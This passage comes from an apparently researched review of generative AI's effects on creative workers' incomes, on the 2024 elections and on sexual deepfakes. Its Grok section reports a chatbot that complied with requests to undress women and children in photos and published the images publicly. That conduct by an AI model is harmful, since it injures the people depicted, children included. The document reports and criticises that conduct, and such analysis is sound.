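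*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, freelance posts for writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. Posts for image-creation jobs fell by 17% after the image generators arrived. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and posts for writing jobs alone fell by 30%.

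The 30% fall in posts and the 5% fall in earnings can be partly reconciled. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid, so the posts that vanished were probably for simple, low-paid work. Losing a $20 product description reduces total pay proportionally less than it reduces the number of posts. The earnings study also ends sooner, only five months after ChatGPT's release. It includes only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023, so it misses anyone who had given up and closed their account by then, which probably makes the loss look smaller. Neither study measured what people earned elsewhere.

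Later research has mostly confirmed that demand for text work fell, but its findings on other work are mixed. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues (2025), which found that demand for writing and translation had fallen, most sharply for short jobs. In work that AI assists more than it replaces, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for beginners. The evidence on images is less consistent. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes an Upwork analysis that found fewer posts and fewer new freelancers in writing and coding, but reports no such effect for image work.

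### Illustrators and photographers

The most careful study of illustrators measures how much they publish, not what they earn. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses tens of millions of posts on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art. NovelAI, an image generator that was very good at this style, launched on 3 October 2022. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Comic artists were a natural comparison group because they drew in the same style for the same audience but had much less competition from AI.

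Illustrators on Pixiv who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. Those who linked to a commercial page, such as a paid subscription, cut theirs by 14.3%. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which could reduce artists' income because they make money by turning viewers into subscribers. Uploads fell most among artists who drew characters popular with AI users. An artist who drew only Pokémon might spread this risk by also drawing characters from *Naruto*.

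That last pattern is the best evidence that AI competition caused the decline, because a general loss of interest in posting art online wouldn't track the characters that AI users preferred. But an illustrator who uploads 10% less has not necessarily lost 10% of her income, since she may be holding pictures back for paying customers or to keep them out of training data. Kim and colleagues also found that the most productive 1% cut back disproportionately, and suggest that earlier studies, which focused on popular artists, exaggerated the typical effect.

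By early 2024, 26% of illustrators surveyed by the Society of Authors, a British writers' and illustrators' union, said they had lost work to AI and 37% said their income had fallen, according to CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse*. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers, animators and other visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. In that survey, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 43% said it had made no difference, and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business.

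These numbers can't be generalized to all artists. Jiang and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, told people the survey was about AI's effects on their work, and paid nothing, so artists with a grievance had more reason to take part. Almost all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI. The differences between answers are still informative. Nine in ten said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, far more than the 54% who said it had reduced their income. Some of the nine in ten are probably describing the state of the market, or commissions they never heard about, and it's hard for freelancers to know why a client didn't get in touch.

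Respondents' experiences varied. An art director had been fired, and a graphic designer was living on a single contract too specialised to replace. An illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers. Publishers often forbade AI, but large companies pressed their staff to use it. A third of respondents said bosses or clients now expected work sooner.

In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) used official statistics to compare more and less exposed artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024. He found little sign of lower earnings through 2023 and mixed evidence of weaker job growth. But he measured exposure to language models, which is a poor guide to which artists compete with Midjourney. The earnings results also end a little over a year after the first good image generators came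 out.

### Writers and translators

The platform studies provide the best evidence about writers' pay, but they mostly cover commercial work such as product descriptions, blog posts and proofreading. They provide little evidence about novelists or journalists. A novelist sells a whole book and can wait years between contracts, so researchers have no monthly count of jobs to follow.

Translators had faced competition from software for much longer. Hui and colleagues cite Yilmaz and co-authors (2023), who found that Google's machine translation had already reduced demand for human translators. A fall in translators' income after 2022 could therefore partly continue an earlier decline. In the same Society of Authors survey, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income, the highest shares of any group.

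Translation work has changed as well as shrunk. In post-editing, an agency runs the text through software and hires a translator to correct the result. The translators in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) found AI tools useful when they chose how to use them, but clients often treated the machine's version as nearly finished and the translator's part as "fixing" it. Post-editing usually pays less per word than translation, on the assumption that corrections are quick. If the software gets the tone of a whole chapter wrong, the translator may have to start again for the lower fee. Job counts don't show this kind of loss because the translator still has work.

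### Voice actors, musicians and the forecasts

There is very little data on what voice actors and musicians earn. The video game and commercials terms cover voice actors, and the union's television animation contracts also include AI protections, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Members Ratify TV/Theatrical, TV Animation Agreements*. All of these apply only to union jobs, so a company that uses a synthetic voice to narrate a training video or an audiobook without approaching the union owes no replica fee.

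Much of the public argument about music relies on a forecast published in December 2024 by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. The study, by the consultancy PMP Strategy, estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of screenwriters' and directors' revenue would be at risk by 2028. These percentages come from a model of how quickly AI music and video will grow and how far they will replace human work, though people often quote them as if they were actual losses. CISAC also has an interest in the result because it campaigns for AI companies to pay its members. In 2024, its member societies collected a record total of about €14 billion. That does not refute a prediction about 2028, and total collections can rise while most recipients' income falls.

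CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, is more open about its method. It assumes that AI will displace between 5% and 15% of demand for stock images, and applies those percentages to a market of about $4.6 billion to get an annual loss of $232 million to $698 million. It offers no measurements to support the percentages and acknowledges that figures for photographers are scarce.

### Why economy-wide studies find so little

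Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism and marketing, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

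Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed work after ChatGPT's release, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that employment among experienced workers was broadly stable and wages changed little. Other economists doubt that AI caused the decline. Many of the young people affected were software developers, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, then stopped when interest rates rose.

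The two findings are compatible, because leaving junior posts unfilled doesn't reduce the pay or hours of a company's existing staff, and the Danish study mostly measured people already in work. Neither study is much use for judging what has happened to illustrators, though. Self-employed illustrators don't appear on a payroll, and the 11 occupations in the Danish study didn't include illustration or translation.

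Simple arithmetic explains most of the remaining gap. Suppose that illustrators, translators and copywriters earn 1% of all the pay in a country, and that AI cuts their income by a fifth. Total pay falls by 0.2%, which a study with a margin of error of 1% couldn't detect even if it included them. But losing a fifth of their income may push some of these workers out of the trade. So a finding that AI has had no measurable effect on earnings doesn't rule out that it has badly hurt translators. Freelance copywriting, in turn, doesn't show what will happen to every office job, because few other workers sell short, self-contained pieces of work to strangers who can easily stop buying.

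### More output, and who makes it

Defenders of the tools argue that counting lost jobs leaves out most of the benefit. A café owner who would never have paid for a menu illustration can make her own, and no artist loses a commission. People who can't draw can now make pictures, and artists who adopt the tools can make more of them.

In *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), Goldberg and his co-author study a large stock-image marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022 but banned them from some parts of the site. They estimate that, where AI images were allowed, the number of new images rose by 136%, the number of active artists by 47%, total sales by 82% and average image quality by 10%.

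For every 100 images the marketplace would have sold without AI images, it sold 182, but sales of human-made images fell by 28%, to about 72. The other 110 were AI images, about 28 of which replaced human-made ones. Most of the AI sales were therefore additional, because buyers wanted more images than they had been getting. But the artists who gained were largely different people from those who lost. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%, and those who stayed moved into niches that AI images didn't fill.

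Studies of people who adopt the tools also find gains. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) followed more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing site and found that those who took up image generators produced about 25% more work, and that viewers were about 50% more likely to mark each picture as a favourite. Such results underlie the claim, repeated in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), that AI increases the value of artists' work, though "value" here means clicks rather than money. The average adopter's pictures became less novel over time, though the most novel ones became more novel.

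Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to a random half of 453 professionals doing writing tasks such as drafting press releases. Those who had it finished 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that short stories written with AI suggestions scored higher for creativity, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but resembled one another more.

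Few established artists have adopted AI to get these gains. Of the artists who were on Pixiv before NovelAI, fewer than 0.5% started to use AI as a main tool. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 85% of respondents never used generative AI in their work. Many artists object to how companies obtained the training data. One illustrator also gave a commercial reason to avoid AI, saying that art directors blacklist anyone caught using it.

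Faster work does not necessarily bring more income, either. An illustrator who finishes a picture in half the time, but whose client then offers half the fee, earns the same per hour and needs twice as many commissions to make the same income. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers rely on the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that, in the longer term, freelancers under pressure to deliver quickly will check AI output instead of practising, and so lose the skills that might have set them apart from it. This effect has not yet been measured. A freelancer who refuses the tools still has to compete on price and speed with others who use them and, unlike a screenwriter, has no contract that limits what a client can ask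 of her.

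## The elections of 2024: predictions and findings

Chesney and Citron had predicted in 2019 that a well-timed deepfake would eventually change the outcome of an election. The first big test came in 2024, when almost three billion people were due to vote in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico, Britain and the United States. By then anyone with a phone could generate a picture or copy a voice.

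### What people expected

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) named false information as the most severe risk of the next two years and warned that generative AI was magnifying it. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, who put extreme weather second and polarisation third, according to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*. The top risk covered false information of every kind, not only deepfakes. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a separate item that included job losses and cyberattacks, ranked 29th.

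Some individuals gave blunter warnings. In Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that such misinformation would "definitely" affect the results, though he didn't know by how much. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

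Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* reports a survey of 9,720 US adults in late August 2024, in which 57% were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread fake information about the candidates. In the same survey, 39% expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the campaign, and 5% mostly for good ones. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers.

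### A recording in Slovakia and a phone call in New Hampshire

Two cases seemed to confirm the warnings. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both denied it, and the news agency AFP declared it a fake the same day. But Slovakia was in its pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss election news. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election.

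The clip reached at least 100,000 people on Facebook and got 30,000 views on Instagram, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*. Štefan Harabin, a former Supreme Court judge, shared it on Telegram, where his post got another 13,000 views. It also spread by email and WhatsApp, where nobody could count how many people received it. The police never found out who made it, and in late 2024 a prosecutor ordered them to investigate a third time.

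Fico's party finished roughly 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two, so the clip would have had to switch about 74,000 people to account for the whole lead. That is more than half of the audience counted on the three platforms, even if nobody was counted twice. A decisive effect therefore looks unlikely, though it can't be ruled out because the uncounted audience may have been large.

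Much of the suspicion came from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) explain that the polls were wrong because distrustful Fico supporters were reluctant to talk to pollsters. A simpler objection is that exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so a recording that changed votes would have changed the exit polls too.

De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to older causes, including long-standing sympathy for Russia, fatigue with the war in Ukraine and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. Over half the population already believed claims about election manipulation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the clip played a key role by bringing out disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative.

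In January 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024), a review of the year for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls and fined the consultant $6 million. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025.

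Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Two sceptics, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argue that it would only have worked on someone who believed the president was phoning in person to tell them not to vote. This is a little unfair, since American voters are used to recorded messages from politicians and could have taken it for one. Biden won the primary anyway, and nobody repeated the trick on that scale before November.

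### The study of 78 election deepfakes

Kapoor and Narayanan made those remarks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which tried to replace anecdotes with a complete list. They examined all 78 entries in the magazine *Wired*'s database of known uses of AI to make political content in the 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether each was intended to deceive and, for those that were, estimated the cost of making similar content without AI.

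Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. In California, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters so that the government couldn't retaliate against real ones. Not all of these cases were harmless, since they also included chatbots that gave wrong answers about elections. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses.

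Kapoor and Narayanan found that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made an equivalent of any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most. One of the videos used a hired actor and no AI. Donald Trump posted pictures implying that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some were AI-generated, but two were real photographs of a supporter in a "Swifties for Trump" T-shirt.

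The list can't show how common such material was, because it contains only what journalists noticed, and they are more likely to notice a striking or clumsy fake than one that fooled everybody. The cost argument is also stronger for a single item than for many. If a fake costs $200 by hand and $1 with AI, the saving hardly matters to someone who wants one robocall, but someone who wants a thousand different videos would pay $1,000 instead of $200,000.

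### How much AI material circulated

Researchers, fact-checkers and Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to measure how much AI-generated content circulated during the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), a sceptical evidence review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, collects the figures in the first five rows below. The last two rows come from a study of X, formerly Twitter.

| Where | Items examined | Share made with AI |
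|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election falsehoods in the News Literacy Project's collection | about 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| X, on the US election | About 2.2 million images | 12.33% |
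| X, on the US election | 24.7 million posts (text) | 1.37% |

The 12% is consistent with the smaller figures because it covers a different kind of material. It is a share of all election images on X, including jokes, posters and patriotic art that nobody would fact-check. Fact-checkers look at claims that might mislead someone, and most of those were ordinary lies, old photographs with new captions, or "cheap fakes", which are genuine recordings cut or slowed down without AI. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes.

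In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025; a later version is titled *Synthetic Politics*), Chen, Ye and colleagues collected posts from July to September 2024 that contained election keywords. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, whether each picture in the posts was AI-generated. The model gave a usable yes-or-no answer for about 90% of the pictures.

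They first tested this detector on 1,200 AI-generated pictures and 1,200 others, and it got an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of AI pictures that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. It doesn't reveal how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. If the two were equally common, sensitivity and specificity would both be 96%, and the correction formula from medicine gives a true share of

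(0.1233 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0833 / 0.92

or about 9%. If all the errors were false alarms the answer would be about 4%, and if all were misses, about 13%. Even this range assumes that the detector does as well on X as in the test, where the human-made pictures were a random sample from LAION's web images. Election posts are full of screenshots, edited photographs and memes, which may be harder to classify.

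The figure for text is less reliable. Chen and colleagues used a different detector for it, also with an F1 score of 0.96. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the detector would wrongly flag 4% of human posts, yet it flagged only 1.37% of all posts. Its false-positive rate on X must therefore be below 4%, but we don't know how far below, and the true share of AI text could be close to zero.

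The study's finding about who shared the pictures is probably more reliable. About 10% of the accounts that shared AI images shared 80% of them. Among the 128 most influential of these accounts, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and the rest had no clear affiliation. But the data stop five weeks before election day and cannot show whether anyone believed the images. *The Meme Is the Message*, a study of 239,526 election images, found that on Instagram, being a meme predicted likes and comments better than being AI-generated did, though memes made with AI got even more engagement.

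### Flattery and mockery

Tuquero reported that most of the political deepfakes in a Purdue University database were satire. The most successful AI images in the American campaign illustrated stories people were already telling. After Trump and his running mate falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, AI pictures on the theme flooded social media, but the claim had spread without them. Foreign propagandists often preferred actors to AI. A video made without AI, which analysts linked to a Russian network, showed a woman falsely accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

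Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, asked people close to the work why they used AI as they did. They interviewed 72 people: fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan around its January 2024 election, and in India, after the vote, also influencers and political consultants who made the material. They sorted portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile:

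| | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned candidate singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate approved, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders' faces in a comic film scene | Deepfakes, in a narrower sense than usual |

Everyone had expected hostile, hidden uses of AI, but these were a small part of what they saw. One Indian consultant said his team had made a picture "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI. The picture still conveyed the message, and nobody could accuse him of forgery. Others spoke of arrests, defamation suits and the loss of future clients. Professional propagandists have some reason to appear scrupulous to researchers, but their account fits the pictures that circulated.

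### Why the sceptics thought the fears overblown

*Don't Panic Yet* and Kapoor and Narayanan give much the same explanation for why AI fakes had little apparent effect on the 2024 elections. A fake has no effect until somebody sees it, and people have limited attention. AI makes false material easier to produce but no easier to put in front of an audience. The internet already held more false material than anyone could read, so new fakes mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.

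Those readers are a minority. Most people get their political news from a few familiar outlets and see little misinformation, while a small group with strong views goes looking for it. People who already think a candidate is a crook don't need a realistic video to convince them, and her admirers will probably doubt even a good one. If demand for misinformation is what limits its spread, crude fakes should do about as well as polished ones, and some did spread widely. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) reported that after Hurricane Helene, a picture of a crying child in a boat with a puppy got millions of views on X. Other users quickly pointed out signs of AI, such as malformed limbs, but people kept sharing it.

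Even people who see political messages are hard to persuade. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on voters' choices. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, which made only a small difference to turnout. Amateurs with image generators are unlikely to do better than professionals who spend billions of dollars and barely change how people vote.

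This last step is less convincing for the case that worried people most, a fake recording of a candidate planning a crime. Such a recording gives voters something new, whereas the 700th advertisement adds little to what they know. *Don't Panic Yet* accepts that people quickly change their beliefs about facts when they trust the source. The experiments also come from a country where both sides advertise heavily, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about demand may apply best to close, polarised contests of that sort. Their argument is harder to apply to Slovakia, where trust in the news is very low.

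### Replies to the sceptics

De Nadal and Jančárik reject the idea that a deepfake decided the Slovak election, but they also think the sceptics go too far. A small group of committed believers can strongly influence politics, as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory did in the United States. Politicians can spread a fake well beyond that group, as several did in Slovakia. Low estimates of misinformation also come mostly from public platforms, while propagandists are moving to encrypted messaging services, where outsiders can't see messages. The Indian WhatsApp study shows that researchers can count some of the misinformation sent privately, but it looked at viral messages, so it would miss a recording that passes quietly between families.

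Any harm to trust would be slower and wouldn't appear in a count of fakes. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that the videos were fake. The paper found little evidence of this effect on a larger scale. Some politicians tried to exploit doubt about what was real. Trump falsely said that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him.

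The sceptics also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the results would have differed noticeably from the polls. That is good evidence against a large effect, but polls can't detect a shift of half a percentage point, which can still decide a close race.

Precautions may partly explain the calm. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, told PolitiFact that such measures mattered. They can't be the whole explanation, because anyone could run an open-weight model that didn't refuse such requests. But to the extent that the precautions worked, the 2024 elections are weak evidence of what would happen without them.

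The 2024 elections are also weak evidence of what better tools will do. Kapoor and Narayanan counter that people predicted the same flood of deepfakes in 2019, before the 2020 election, and again in 2023, and that more realism won't help a forger if realism was never the obstacle. Daepp and colleagues disagree with them about the obstacle, and think fear of the law and of a ruined reputation held deepfakes back more than cost or a lack of demand did. Those fears restrain a consultant in Delhi but not someone posting anonymously from abroad. Daepp and colleagues also found that Indian operators used ChatGPT to reword the same message many times so that it wouldn't look like spam, and that Taiwanese researchers had seen suspected fake accounts argue fluently in several languages. Neither use depends on a realistic face or voice, so a count of deepfakes would miss both.

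The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (April 2026) described much heavier use of deepfakes in politics. Most of the state laws it discussed only required campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

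## Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices: consent to the use of a likeness

Sexual deepfakes were becoming common while researchers were finding fewer political deepfakes than people had feared. In late January 2024, explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it after about 17 hours, and X temporarily blocked searches for her name. The fakes were non-consensual intimate images, meaning sexual images of a real person, photographed or generated, made or shared without that person's agreement.

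In October 2023, a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and her friends, and passed them around on Snapchat. Unlike Swift, Berry didn't have lawyers or millions of fans to report the posts. Her family spent about nine months trying to get the pictures taken down, and Snapchat removed them only after a US senator intervened.

### From celebrities to classmates

In 2019, deepfake pornography mostly showed famous women and appeared on specialist sites. One of the largest, MrDeepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). "Nudify" apps and websites, the successors to DeepNude, offered fakes of anyone. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had drawn about 200 million visits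 in six months, or 33 million a month. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the ten largest drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026. The two lists of sites differ, but two years of lawsuits and new laws clearly hadn't driven users away.

Some of those customers are schoolchildren. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils passed around fake nudes of more than 20 girls in 2023, the youngest aged 11. A youth court gave 15 pupils a year's probation. In December 2024, prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged two boys from one private school in connection with 347 images and videos of 60 girls.

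### How common it is

Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% reported being victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to behaviour such as making or sharing them. The first figure may be too low, because people can't report fakes they don't know about. But when percentages are this small, a few careless or joking answers can also raise them noticeably.

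Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. About 6% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 13% said they knew a victim personally. The Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed American high school students and found that 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the previous school year. A whole school can hear about a single case, so this figure doesn't measure how many students were victims.

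The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These counts depend on where a small team looked, so they can't be used to estimate how much material exists. Better video generators are still the obvious explanation for the steep rise in videos. Girls made up 94% of the illegal AI images that the charity assessed in the first ten months of 2025.

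Some training data also contained real child sexual abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported on a search of LAION-5B, the collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion. He compared digital fingerprints of its pictures with those of known abuse images, so that he didn't have to look at any. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and child-protection organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The confirmed images were a tiny share of the 5.85 billion in the collection, and it is uncertain how much they affected any model's output. But each showed the abuse of a real child, and LAION could not clean the models that others had already trained.

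### What it does to victims

Most of the evidence on harm comes from interviews. McGlynn and colleagues (2021) interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and described isolation, broken relationships and a feeling that their existence was under threat. The interviews predate today's image generators, so they can't show whether a fake hurts as much as a real photograph. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, review later work on fakes and list extortion, harassment, stalking and humiliation in front of people the victim knows. Posters often attach the victim's name or other identifying details, and a stalker who uses these to find her workplace is just as dangerous if he knows the picture is fake.

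Women in public life are frequent targets. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. These figures are minimums, because the research could count only publicly visible deepfakes. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said in October 2026 that nudifier sites had targeted 60 of its members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

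### Grok at the turn of 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X and answers people in public threads. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. Earlier abusers had needed a specialist tool and then somewhere to post the result, whereas Grok made the picture and published it at once, often where the woman and her followers would see it.

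Three groups analysed the images separately. Conger and colleagues, at *The New York Times*, used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, did the same with another 20,000 for AI Forensics, a research organisation. A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), looked at public conversations in which Grok had produced an image, after X had announced restrictions.

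| Study | Period | Items examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children |
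| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | About 3% produced a sexual image of a real person on request |

The first two results agree well, since 81% of 53% is 43%. Applying the newspaper's share to all of Grok's images gives 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. Applying the campaign group's share gives about three million sexualised pictures of people of either sex and any age over a slightly longer period, but the group's definition of sexualised included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear. All three of the early studies classified pictures by what they showed and did not establish whether the people in them had consented.

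The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without accounting for mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the evidence, because the group's definition of a sexualised image could include a picture of a child in swimwear that is abusive but falls short of the legal threshold. Illegal material was certainly a problem, however. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

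The fall to 3% doesn't mean X had removed almost all of the problem. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for a sexual image and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. In 57 of these the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so the image may have been consensual. The researchers couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed. But the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, after X had said it would stop. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, which suggests closing a few accounts would have helped.

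About 81% of the people targeted in that study appeared to be women, compared with nearly all of those on deepfake sites in 2019. The difference may be partly because people also used Grok to mock male politicians and celebrities. The study classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but that figure is unreliable because the model that sorted people by public role was right only 52% of the time.

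### What X did, and what regulators did

On 8 January 2026, X limited image generation by its Grok account to paying subscribers. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still use it to digitally undress people. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", but the restriction did not cover Grok's own app or website. TechSpot reported that X also promised to treat people who asked for illegal images like people who uploaded them, which put the responsibility on users.

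Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not yet made findings. The regulator can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it has warned that British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

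The European case was also unresolved in early December. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just better enforcement of its existing rules.

### How the laws work

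The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, has a criminal part and a part for platforms. The criminal part makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a fake that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private.

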